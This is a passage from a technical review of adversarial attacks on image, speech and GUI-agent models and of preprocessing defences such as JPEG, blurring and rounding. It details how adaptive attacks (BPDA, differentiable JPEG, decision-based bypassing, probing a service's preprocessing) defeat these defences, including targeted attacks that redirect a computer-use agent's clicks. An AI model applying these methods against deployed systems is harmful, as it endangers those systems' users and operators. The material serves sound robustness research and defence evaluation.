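High-frequency patterns alternate over a few pixels, and low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image. Aydemir and colleagues credit their results mainly to removing high frequencies, but did not measure the perturbations' frequencies. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that the early success of blurring and JPEG reinforced a mistaken belief that adversarial perturbations must be high-frequency because people can't see them. Removing low frequencies would not be a fair comparison, because they also carry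 most of the information about what the picture shows.

Part of the disagreement may come from how people judge a spectrum. Liu and colleagues found one attack whose perturbations had nearly equal strength at all 64 JPEG frequencies, so about 75% of their energy lies outside the coarsest 16. Photographs have most of their energy at coarse frequencies, so an evenly spread perturbation stands out most at the fine ones, where the photograph is weakest. This can make the perturbation seem more high-frequency than it is.

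*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that the spectrum of adversarial perturbations depends on both the dataset and the frequencies the model relies on. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, perturbations still did significant damage after a filter had removed either their high or their low frequencies.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) used wavelets to split images into frequency bands, and tested FGSM and PGD on four networks and three datasets. Clean and attacked images differed most in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands, but no choice of wavelet completely separated the perturbation from the image. The study measured the difference by cosine similarity, which compares a perturbation with the image content in the same band, so a strong perturbation can produce a small measured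 difference in a band with a lot of image content.

These spectra describe only the perturbations that ordinary attacks find. To learn whether low-frequency perturbations also work, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, restricted an attack to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. They took the preprocessing step from each of the four best defences in a 2017 NeurIPS competition and put it in front of the same adversarially trained network, instead of the defence's own set of classifiers. The four steps were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a mixture of geometric changes, and median smoothing.

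The attacker built perturbations against the network alone, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, or 32/255 when aiming for a particular wrong label. Low-frequency perturbations always did better than perturbations restricted to the same number of other frequencies, so their advantage did not come simply from searching fewer frequencies. They also beat unrestricted perturbations by a wide margin on the defended systems. Low-frequency perturbations succeeded exactly as often against the winning defence, the denoiser, as against the undefended network.

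A blur behaves similarly. In the narrowest low-frequency band that Sharma and colleagues used, the shortest wavelength is about 19 pixels. The earlier Gaussian blur, which almost erases one-pixel stripes, keeps roughly 90% or more of the amplitude of every wave in this band.

Restricting an attack to low frequencies does not always help the attacker. On an undefended network, the restricted attack did worse than the unrestricted one because it excluded useful high-frequency changes. On CIFAR-10, the restriction brought no similar benefit, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of frequencies in a 32-by-32-pixel image. They also found that people can see the low-frequency perturbations at 16/255, so such attacks may be easier to notice than one would expect from the budget.

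Surprisingly small low-frequency perturbations can fool the undefended model. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack to the lowest frequencies of an ImageNet image.

| Dimensions available to the attacker | Attack success | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ |
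| 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ |

With one sixty-fourth of the dimensions, the attack still succeeded on every image, and the perturbations were only about 1.6 times as long. The rule from Godfrey and colleagues predicts a factor of 8 for a random subspace of that size. A transformation that passes only low frequencies can therefore remove over 98% of the dimensions without greatly increasing the distance to the nearest error, if the classifier still responds to the remaining dimensions in the same way.

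Middle frequencies can be even better for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed. Sielmann (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, changed JPEG coefficients directly and measured how successful and how visible each attack was. Attacks on middle frequencies often had the best ratio of success to visibility, most clearly when the defender used JPEG. This is likely because JPEG rounds the highest frequencies most coarsely, while people notice changes at low frequencies more easily.

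### Choosing JPEG steps for a classifier

JPEG's standard quantization steps suit human vision, but they may remove detail that a classifier needs. Liu and colleagues designed Feature Distillation to keep that detail. They used the statistics of the JPEG coefficients to estimate which frequencies matter most to the classifier. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that the method uses small steps for those frequencies to preserve accuracy and large steps for the others to remove the perturbation.

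Liu and colleagues report accuracy above 90% on adversarial images from several common attacks, with a loss of at most 1% on clean images. A uniform step of 40 had lowered accuracy on clean images by 7.5%, so adapting the steps to the classifier avoided most of that loss. The adapted steps are well suited to countering an attack spread evenly over all frequencies, since much of the perturbation then falls where the steps are large.

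The small steps preserve the frequencies that most influence the classifier's answer, and an attacker can use the same frequencies to change it. High accuracy against perturbations that ignore these steps doesn't show how accurate the system would be against perturbations concentrated in those frequencies.

### Screens, robots and speech

Recent tests outside image classification show the same pattern. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) attacked OS-Atlas and UGround, two models that help software agents use a computer. Each model takes a screenshot and an instruction and outputs the coordinates to click. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the correct element, and a targeted attack succeeds if it lands on an element the attacker chose. Ran and Zhao used 100 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 16/255, then applied either JPEG at quality 75 or a light Gaussian blur.

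| Model and preprocessing | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Targeted attacks lost even more of their success than untargeted ones. A weakened perturbation may still push the click off the correct button without sending it to the one the attacker chose.

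Some of the remaining untargeted successes are probably due to JPEG compression rather than the attack. Ran and Zhao calculated success over the tasks that each model had solved without preprocessing, 1,071 of them for OS-Atlas. On clean inputs, JPEG reduces the number of tasks OS-Atlas solves by a net 63, so compression alone makes the model fail at least 5.9% of those 1,071. The corresponding figure for UGround is about 0.9%. For tasks that fail under compression alone, the feasible set contains δ = 0.

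In control tasks, the benefit depends on what the agent needs to see. *ARB4WM* tested JPEG, median filtering and added noise on agents that control simulated robots and other mechanical systems from camera images. JPEG and median filtering recovered the most performance when the attacker ignored them, but much less when the attacker took them into account. Across the eight tasks, filtering helped most when a robot arm had to slide a plate, and least when a cart had to balance a pole. The proposed explanation is that the plate and its goal remain recognisable after filtering, but blurring the thin pole hides the small movements the agent must correct.

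*ARB4WM* expresses the benefit as a recovery score, the share of the attack's damage to performance that the filter reverses. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means a return to the performance of the unfiltered, unattacked agent. A negative score means the filter lowered performance under attack even further. Because the score combines the harm the filter does with the harm it prevents, it doesn't show how much the filter lowers performance when there is no attack.

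An agent also sees a stream of images, so a filter may not have to stop every perturbation. Attacks on every second frame still did substantial damage, but attacks on every fourth or sixth frame did little more damage than random noise. If these results carry over to filtering, blocking the perturbation in most frames might be enough, at least against an attacker who doesn't know about the filter.

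In speech recognition, the transformation can do more harm than the attack. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) compares neural codecs with the ordinary formats MP3 and Opus, using 1,000 recordings and two speech recognisers, Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. Neural codecs compress sound into entries from learned codebooks and then reconstruct it. The attack could change each waveform sample by at most 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives the word error rate, so lower is better.

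| Input to the recogniser | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech, no codec | 5.25% | 3.94% |
| Attacked speech, no codec | 38.46% | 10.06% |
| Attacked speech, MP3 | 19.59% | 17.51% |
| Attacked speech, Opus | 19.22% | 16.66% |
| Attacked speech, EnCodec (neural) | 10.53% | 5.67% |
| Attacked speech, DAC (neural) | 11.07% | 6.28% |
| Attacked speech, Mimi (neural) | 8.94% | 5.17% |

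Random noise within the same budget had almost no effect on either recogniser. MP3 and Opus raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate above what the attack alone caused, probably because such strong compression distorts the speech itself. The neural codecs harmed recognition much less. If the attack doesn't improve transcription on average, Mimi can add at most 3.7 percentage points to Whisper's error rate on clean speech and 1.2 to wav2vec 2.0's.

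Prescott and colleagues also varied the number of codebooks. With too few, the codec damaged the speech, and with too many, it preserved more of the perturbation, so a middle setting often worked best. This advantage largely disappeared under an attack that took the codec into account.

### What a survival rate measures

For each input, an unaware attack usually finds one perturbation in the undefended set. The survival rate is the share of these perturbations that are also in the feasible set.

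The number of successful attacks is therefore a minimum for the number of nonempty feasible sets. At 10/255, Dziugaite and colleagues measured 17% accuracy after JPEG, so the feasible set is nonempty for at least 83% of the images, including those that the system misclassifies without an attack. A failed attack rules out only the perturbation it tried. In the two-pixel example, a slightly larger perturbation in the same direction succeeded.

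The survival rate doesn't estimate what share of the undefended set survives either, because attacks use the gradient of the bare classifier to find perturbations rather than sampling them at random, and each attack has its own stopping rule. Even the ranking of two defences can depend on the attack. In the 2017 comparison by Guo and colleagues, with perturbations made against the retrained networks, quilting scored higher than total variance minimisation under FGSM (39.55% to 31.37%) but lower under Carlini–Wagner (30.51% to 48.41%).

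A low survival rate is possible even if T gives no protection. Suppose T flips every photograph left to right, and f is as accurate and as easy to attack on flipped photographs as on the originals. Flipping only rearranges the pixels, so it preserves every distance and volume. The feasible set for a photograph is then a mirror image of the undefended set for the flipped photograph, and on average it is as large and as close as it would be without the flip. Yet a perturbation made for the original reaches the classifier mirrored, and may well fail. An attacker who knows about the flip can attack the flipped photograph and flip the resulting perturbation back.

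## How are surviving perturbations searched for?

Flipping a perturbation back is easy to do by hand. For other transformations, the chain rule gives gradients through T, so projected gradient descent (PGD) can run on the whole defended system instead of on f alone. Researchers usually evaluate defences with such a search, because proofs exist for few systems and mostly for small budgets. However, T often prevents the search from finding a surviving perturbation even if one exists, and a search that finds nothing is then uninformative.

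### The chain rule through T

PGD needs to know how each original pixel affects the loss L. Let x′ be the current perturbed image and z = T(x′) the image that reaches the classifier. The chain rule gives

∇ₓL = Jᵀ∇_zL,

where J is the Jacobian of T at x′. One round of the aware attack then goes as follows:

1. Apply T to x′, and run f on the result.
2. Work backwards through f to find how each transformed value affects the loss.
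3. Multiply by Jᵀ to translate this into effects of the original pixels.
4. Take a small step, then pull x′ back into the budget and the pixel range. The budget limits δ itself, not the change that remains after T.

The third step can reverse the direction of the attack on some pixels. Suppose T replaces each of two pixels with their average, and f computes the score 2z₁ − z₂, which the attacker wants to lower. The best attack on f alone darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. Multiplying the weights (2, −1) by Tᵀ gives (0.5, 0.5), so the attacker should darken both pixels when T is applied first.

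*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that this is often enough for an attacker when the transformation is smooth.

### Where rounding stops the search

The graph of a rounding function is a staircase. Its slope is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps. When rounding to the nearest 10, the values 23 and 23.5 both become 20, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero, even though a larger change to the value could affect the loss.

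PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is zero here, so the image never leaves its starting point. A random start only changes where the image gets stuck, and extra rounds or a larger budget don't help. In JPEG, every path from a pixel to the classifier passes through the rounding of coefficients. This rounding makes the whole gradient zero, even though the colour conversion and the cosine transform have usable derivatives.

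A defender who runs this attack will measure high accuracy, but only because of gradient masking. Besides a success rate that fails to grow with the budget, Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms in which a weaker search finds errors that a stronger one misses. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, an attack without access to gradients may beat one that has them, or random sampling of 100,000 or more points may find errors where the gradient search finds none.

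### Replacing the staircase with a curve

Shin and Song made JPEG usable for gradient attacks by replacing its rounding function. If u is a coefficient divided by its quantization step and ⌊u⌉ is the nearest whole number, their substitute is

⌊u⌉ + (u − ⌊u⌉)³.

Its slope is 3(u − ⌊u⌉)².

| u | True rounding | Substitute | Slope of substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 2 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 2.30 | 2 | 2.027 | 0.27 |
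| 2.45 | 2 | 2.091 | 0.61 |
| 2.55 | 3 | 2.909 | 0.61 |

The substitute never differs from true rounding by more than an eighth of a step. It still jumps by three-quarters of a step at each cell boundary, but its slope is nonzero almost everywhere. The slope is greatest near the boundaries, so the gradient gives most weight to coefficients that a small perturbation can push across a boundary.

However, the slope doesn't show which boundary is closer. A coefficient at 2.45 needs to rise by only 0.05 to round to 3 but fall by 0.95 to round to 1, and the slope is the same in both directions. The slope is also zero at whole numbers. If a photograph has already gone through JPEG with the same step sizes, nearly all its coefficients are at whole numbers, so the first gradient is almost zero. Starting from a random perturbation or resizing the photograph first moves the coefficients away from whole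 numbers.

### What "691×" compares

Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 classifier on the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set. They ran ten rounds of search using the substitute, then tested each perturbed image with a real JPEG encoder and decoder.

Because perturbations fitted to one quality setting often fail at another, as noted earlier, they also attacked four systems jointly: JPEG at qualities 25, 50 and 75, and no JPEG. At each round, they added up the four gradients, giving system i the weight

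1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ).

A system with a much higher loss than the others gets little weight, since the attack has probably already succeeded against it. The search then concentrates on the rest.

The table gives the success of targeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 7/255.

| Perturbation built for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG (unaware) | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
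| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four systems | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The paper's headline claim of a "691× greater success rate" comes from quality 25, where the joint attack succeeded on 69.1% of images and the unaware attack on 0.1%. That 0.1% is a single image out of 1,000. If one more had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 346. The joint attack raised the success rate by a factor of 105 at quality 50 and only 9 at quality 75. With a budget of 9/255, the joint attack did better at quality 25, succeeding on 82.9% of images (given as 89.2% in the text), but the ratio fell to 276 because the unaware attack succeeded on three images. The percentages are more informative than the ratio. JPEG at quality 25 stopped almost every unaware targeted attack, but fewer than a third of the joint ones.

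The difference is smaller for untargeted attacks because they are easier. At 3/255, accuracy at quality 25 was 60.2% on clean images, 44.2% under the unaware attack and 10.6% under the joint one.

The joint attack looks for perturbations in the intersection of four feasible sets, which can't be larger than any one of them. This restriction weakened the attack at a small budget. With untargeted attacks at 1/255, accuracy at quality 25 was 27.9% under the joint attack and 12.9% under the attack built for that quality. In the targeted test at 7/255, however, the joint attack did slightly better than the specialised one even at quality 25. Every perturbation it found there also belonged to the set that the specialised attack was searching, so the specialised attack had missed some members of that set.

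An attacker may instead search adaptively for the JPEG quality setting that suits the target. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, 2025) combines this search with an attack that balances success against the visibility of the perturbation. The paper reports that the combined method outperforms earlier JPEG-resistant PGD-style attacks for the same amount of perturbation.

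### Closer imitations of JPEG

The substitute only approximates JPEG, so a perturbation optimised against it may still fail against real JPEG. The final test therefore has to use the real encoder and decoder.

The mismatch grows as compression gets stronger. *Differentiable JPEG* (Reich, Debnath et al., 2024) reviews the existing substitutes and introduces one that is closer to the standard. It attributes the earlier substitutes' failures at low quality to missing operations. Real JPEG rounds its step sizes down to whole numbers, keeps them within fixed limits, and clips decoded pixel values to the valid range. The new version includes differentiable forms of all three operations.

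On average, it improved on the best previous substitute by 3.47 decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two images agree. This means the root-mean-square error was about a third smaller. Under strong compression, the gain reached 9.51 decibels, or an error about two-thirds smaller.

### The real transformation forwards, a stand-in backwards

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids the mismatch in the classifier's input. Athalye and colleagues proposed it for defences with missing or misleading gradients. It uses two functions, the real T and a differentiable stand-in g that behaves similarly:

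1. Run the real T on x′, and give the result to f.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at T(x′).
3. Pass that gradient back through g instead of T.
4. Take a step, pull x′ back into the budget and the pixel range, and repeat.

The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. It suits transformations whose output resembles their input. It also makes the third step trivial, because the attacker applies the gradient at T(x′) directly to x′. Researchers who train networks with rounded weights call this method the straight-through estimator.

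Suppose T rounds to tens, a pixel has the value 23, and f makes an error if it receives 30. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA uses the gradient of f at 20, the value f receives. This gradient points upwards, so BPDA raises the pixel by one level to 24. That still rounds to 20, so f still gives the right answer and the stand-in gradient is unchanged. BPDA therefore takes another step, to 25, which rounds to 30. The attack succeeds even though neither step alone would have changed what f receives.

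Each BPDA step is less accurate than a step with the true gradient, so the attack often needs more of them. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for 100 to 10,000 steps. They also tried using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, and found this completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. Shin and Song succeeded with their substitute in both passes, as did *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), which applied the same cubic to JPEG and to colour rounding. This probably worked because the cubic is so close to true rounding that f receives almost the same image.

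The two methods also work well together. One version of *Differentiable JPEG* uses a straight-through estimator to bring the forward result closer to real JPEG. A stand-in can also be a trained network, as in Räber and colleagues' attack on learned codecs.

Athalye and colleagues attacked JPEG in 2018 using an identity backward pass. *MetaCloak-JPEG* later put a straight-through estimator inside a JPEG layer and presented the estimator's use for adversarial perturbations as new, despite this earlier work.

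### When BPDA fails

The identity is a poor approximation of T when T moves pixels. If T flips the image horizontally, the gradient at the left edge of the flipped image should be applied to the right edge of the original, but BPDA with the identity applies it to the left edge.

The identity also does not account for directions that T removes. In the example with two averaged pixels and weights (2, −1), BPDA with the identity darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. Under an L∞ budget, PGD changes both by the same amount, so their average does not change and the attack makes no progress until a pixel reaches the end of its range. Darkening both pixels would have worked. JPEG's colour subsampling averages pixels in a similar way.

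The remedy is to replace only the operation that lacks a useful gradient, as BPDA does in its general form. For JPEG, an attacker can keep the exact derivatives of the linear steps and use a stand-in for the rounding alone. If the stand-in is the identity, the division by each step size cancels against the later multiplication. The gradient then contains no information about how coarsely JPEG rounds each pattern, and the attack may use up its perturbation allowance on fine detail that never survives. Using the cubic's slope avoids this because it gives little weight to coefficients in the middle of their cells.

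Experiments support the need for the transformation's output to resemble its input. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) tested BPDA on six published preprocessing defences. After 50 rounds, accuracy was below 5% for five of them, including JPEG and bit-depth reduction. Only Feature Distillation, the version of JPEG with steps chosen for a classifier, resisted the attack. Three further defences, which used random operations to change the image much more, also resisted. The paper attributes the resistance of these three to the large difference between their input and output, since the identity stand-in assumes the two are similar. An attack using a stand-in closer to the transformation might still succeed.

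### Results against published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven seemed robust because of poor gradients. The team's new attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh.

One of the six, thermometer encoding, is a fixed form of rounding. It turns each colour value into a row of digits that fills up like a thermometer. With ten digits, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), its designers' attack reduced accuracy to 50%. BPDA, using a ramp in place of each digit's sudden switch, reduced it to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget.

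The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. They blame the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one. The designers' results already contained a warning sign, because perturbations made on a different network, without the model's gradients, had lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack that used those gradients.

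The group also included the five transformations that Guo, Rana and colleagues had tested on ImageNet. For JPEG and bit-depth reduction, Athalye and colleagues used BPDA with the identity. Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting involve random choices, so for these three the researchers averaged gradients over many of those choices. They also used BPDA for the last two.

The strongest of the five defences had kept over 60% accuracy under earlier attacks with an L2 norm of 1% of the image's norm. At the same budget, the new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and reached every randomly chosen target label. The root-mean-square change at that budget is about 0.005, or 1.3 levels on a 0–255 scale. (The paper's text gives 0.05, but its summary table gives 0.005, which is consistent with the 1% norm.) Athalye and colleagues report the 0% accuracy only for the strongest defence, so it doesn't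 show how quickly JPEG or bit-depth reduction fails on its own.

JPEG also fails as a defense for more recent classifiers. *DRIFT* (2025) used BPDA to attack it on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, a newer design, and robust accuracy dropped close to zero on all four.

Different searches find different perturbations, so Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose two attacks each break a different half of the images. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, even though the two together show that the feasible set is nonempty for every image.

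### Searching only what T retains

If T leaves certain images unchanged, an attacker can search among those and ignore T. Athalye and colleagues write the perturbed image as x′ = h(s), where s is a list of adjustable numbers and h is a differentiable function chosen so that T(h(s)) = h(s) for every s. The defended system then outputs f(h(s)), and the attacker can adjust s by ordinary gradient descent.

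For a transformation that keeps only some principal components, s would be the strengths of those components. The low-frequency attacks by Sharma and colleagues use a looser version of the idea, since a blur leaves low-frequency patterns almost unchanged.

T may change even the clean image, which complicates the search. Removing a photograph's fine detail can require a larger change than the budget allows, in which case T changes every image within the budget. For a linear filter, the attacker can instead keep the original photograph intact and restrict only the perturbation to the directions the filter retains.

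Searching only the directions that T retains doesn't weaken the best attack under an L2 budget, but it can under an L∞ budget. Suppose T passes on only the quantity 2δ₁ + δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to two pixels, and the attacker needs to raise it by 5. The perturbation along the retained direction is (2, 1), with a largest change of 2. Raising both pixels by about 1.67 has the same effect on the output and fits a smaller L∞ budget, but the restricted search would miss this perturbation because part of it lies in a removed direction.

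The method also depends on T behaving exactly as expected. Defense-GAN replaces each image with a similar one from a trained image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The actual defence uses an imperfect search to find a match, and it changed the digits enough to make this attack fail. When they switched to BPDA, they had a success rate of 45%.

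### Attacks that see only the answers

People attacking an online service usually see only its final answers. They can still estimate a gradient by submitting slightly different images near the decision boundary and recording which ones change the answer. HopSkipJump, one of the strongest attacks of this kind, averages many random directions after multiplying each by +1 or -1, depending on the answer.

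A transformation makes many of these queries useless. If T shrinks a picture from 1024×1024 to 224×224 pixels by keeping individual pixels and discarding the other 95%, most of each random change never reaches the classifier. If T rounds coarsely, a small random change leaves most of the rounded values unchanged.

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) reports that a single preprocessing step can make existing attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet up to seven times less effective, measured by the average L2 length of the perturbations found, which rose from 3.7 to 28.5. In the plotted cases, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and attacks that ignored the preprocessing never did as well as those that accounted for it.

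Their first method, the Bypassing Attack, suits cropping and resizing:

1. Crop or shrink the image to the size that the classifier uses.
2. Run any existing attack on this small image. The service accepts images of any size and leaves one of the right size unchanged, so every query reaches the classifier intact.
3. Find the smallest change to the full-size original that produces the successful small image.

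Resizing is linear, so the last step has an exact solution. If M is the resizing matrix and M⁺ its pseudo-inverse, the attacker multiplies the difference between the attacked and the clean small image by M⁺ and adds the result to the full-size image. When M averages two pixels, for example, the change with the smallest L2 norm that raises the average by 1 is to add 1 to both pixels, rather than 2 to one of them.

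Bypassing needs a transformation that changes nothing when applied a second time and whose outputs vary continuously. Rounding meets only the first condition, because an attack can't move gradually between rounded images. The second method, the Biased-Gradient Attack, works for rounding and JPEG as well:

1. Draw random images near the current one, and apply T to each before submitting it.
2. Average the differences that remain after T, with signs from the service's answers. This estimates the gradient with respect to the transformed image, using only directions that T retains.
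3. Translate the estimate back to the original pixels through a differentiable version of T. For rounding and JPEG, this uses Shin and Song's cubic.
4. When the search ends, look for the smallest change to the original that gives the same transformed image.

The table gives the average L2 length of untargeted HopSkipJump perturbations. Without preprocessing, it was 3.6.

| Preprocessing | Unaware | Bypassing | Biased-Gradient |
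|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1024 to 224, bilinear averaging | 25.5 | 6.0 | not reported |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | not applicable | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | not applicable | 1.5 |

Wasted perturbation accounts for almost all of the loss in the first two rows. If the discarded pixels carry as much change as the others, the perturbation is longer than necessary by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of pixel counts. Sitawarin and colleagues calculate this excess as 14% for cropping. For resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels, the factor is 4.57, which raises 3.6 to 16.5, matching the measured value.

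Bilinear resizing, by contrast, does increase the distance to the nearest error found. The aware attack still needed a distance of 6.0, because the attacker has to change several pixels in the original to change one pixel of the small image.

The preprocessing-aware attack needed a smaller perturbation with JPEG than against the classifier alone. Rounding enlarges a change that crosses a rounding boundary, which may help the attacker. JPEG may also have moved some clean images closer to being misclassified, or caused them to be misclassified before any attack. Targeted attacks recovered less fully from rounding. With 4-bit rounding, making HopSkipJump aware of the preprocessing reduced the perturbation size it needed from 63.7 to 39.3, compared with 32.2 without preprocessing.

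Chaining transformations also widened the gap between attacks that account for them and attacks that don't. For a targeted attack through resizing, cropping and JPEG compression at quality 60, accounting for the transformations reduced the average perturbation length from 283.1 to 153.7.

### Finding out which transformation a service uses

Keeping T secret doesn't add much protection if T is a common transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues identify it by guessing and checking. They first use about 40 queries to find two images that differ by one level in a single pixel but that the model classifies differently. Almost any further change to the images will put both on the same side of the decision boundary.

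They then guess a transformation, such as JPEG at quality 80, and alter both images in ways that this transformation would cancel. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same two inputs as before, so its answers still differ. If the guess is wrong, the alterations usually reach the classifier and change at least one answer. Repeating the test a few times makes a false match unlikely.

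On models hosted by Hugging Face, which runs a public library of AI models, identifying a crop took 52 queries on average, and identifying a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 took 70. An arbitrary resizing step took 632, or about 49 if the attacker tried only common settings. An attacker needs to make these queries only once and can then attack any number of images. The method works only if the true transformation is on the attacker's list, so a custom-built step would be harder to identify.

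### Twelve settings, attacked with and without awareness

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) ran both kinds of search on the same preprocessing steps. Its target is a system in which a small model on a local device labels most images itself but sends an image to a larger model in the cloud if the probabilities of its top two labels differ by less than 0.72. The attacker wants to overload the cloud, so a perturbation succeeds if it brings that difference below 0.72, whether or not the label changes. In the definition of the feasible set, this condition replaces f(T(x + δ)) ≠ y.

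The main measure is attacked offload, the share of all 1,000 attacked test images that the device sends to the cloud. The device sends 46.3% of the clean images, and without preprocessing, the attack raised that share to 99.9%.

Gu and colleagues tested JPEG at three qualities, bit-depth reduction at three levels, random noise at three strengths, a median filter, random resizing with padding, and a combination of bit-depth reduction and median filtering. They attacked CIFAR-100 images with 40 rounds of PGD at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The unaware attack ignored the preprocessing. The aware attack used BPDA for JPEG, bit-depth reduction and median filtering, replacing each with the identity in the backward pass. For noise and resizing, it averaged gradients over eight random draws.

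JPEG at quality 50 gave the best protection against the unaware attack, but 85.6% of attacked images were still sent to the cloud. Under the aware attack, that share returned to at least 99.8% in all 12 settings and reached exactly 100% in six. Repeating the aware attacks with two other random seeds changed the results by at most 0.2 percentage points. The strongest settings lowered the small model's accuracy on clean images by up to 6.1 points and raised the share of clean images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points.

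However, the paired test used a large budget. Without preprocessing, attacked offload already reached at least 99.9% at 0.5/255, one-sixteenth of that budget. Attacked offload could therefore have stayed near 100% even if a filter had forced the attacker to use perturbations ten times as large. Repeating the aware attacks at budgets around 0.5/255 would show whether any of the 12 settings increases the size of the smallest successful perturbation.

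## Can a transformation enlarge the set?

A filter that weakens every perturbation can still make more of them succeed. For an image of two pixels and an L2 budget of 1, the permitted perturbations fill a disc. Suppose the classifier, without the filter, errs when the first pixel rises by at least 0.5 and the second changes by at most 0.1. The perturbations that cause errors form a narrow strip. The perturbation (0.7, 0.15) lies outside it because it changes the second pixel by more than 0.1.

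The filter T = diag(1, 1/2) leaves the clean image unchanged, preserves changes to the first pixel and halves changes to the second. After filtering, the same perturbation becomes (0.7, 0.075), which is inside the strip. The preimage of the strip is twice as wide as the strip, so it covers almost twice as much of the disc.

| Filter | Preimage of the strip | Share of the disc | Distance to the nearest error |
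|---|---|---|---|
| None | first ≥ 0.5, second within ±0.1 | 3.2% | 0.5 |
| diag(1, 1/2) | first ≥ 0.5, second within ±0.2 | 6.3% | 0.5 |
| diag(0.9, 1/2) | first ≥ 0.56, second within ±0.2 | 5.6% | 0.56 |

The filter in the last row weakens every perturbation by at least 10%. A random perturbation becomes more likely to cause an error, even though the smallest successful one becomes longer. Weakening perturbations can't make errors more likely if the decision boundary is flat and the margin stays fixed, because a stronger push towards the boundary then always helps. But a perturbation can overshoot the strip, so weakening it can make it succeed.

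A filter that leaves the clean image unchanged and never lengthens a perturbation can't bring the nearest error closer. If a perturbation δ succeeds through the filter, the filtered perturbation Tδ is no longer than δ and fools the classifier without the filter. A transformation can bring errors closer by enlarging some changes, as rounding does, by moving the clean image towards an error, or by letting a few input values determine the whole output, as many image-shrinking programs do.

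### How a scaler ignores most of a photograph

Many image classifiers accept only one image size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so a scaler shrinks larger photographs first. It computes each pixel of the small image as a weighted average over a window of the large one, using weights that form the scaler's kernel. If the windows are narrower than the distance between their centers, the scaler never reads the pixels in the gaps.

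Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a bound on the share r of pixels that count. For a kernel of width σ and an image shrunk by a factor β in each direction,

r ≤ (σ/β)².

Nearest-neighbour scaling copies each output pixel from a single input pixel, so σ = 1. Shrinking a photograph from 896 to 224 pixels a side gives β = 4 and r = 1/16. The scaler reads only 50,176 of the 802,816 pixels, so an attacker who controls those pixels controls everything the classifier receives, while the other fifteen-sixteenths can still show a person the original picture.

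How much this helps the attacker depends on the norm. To change every value in the small image by s under nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker only needs to change one pixel in each 4×4 block by s, which gives a root-mean-square change of s/4 over the large image. If the scaler averages the whole block, the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm changes all sixteen pixels by s, and the root-mean-square change is s. The narrow nearest-neighbour kernel therefore reduces the root-mean-square change by a factor of four. It gives no advantage under an L∞ limit, because the largest change is s in both cases.

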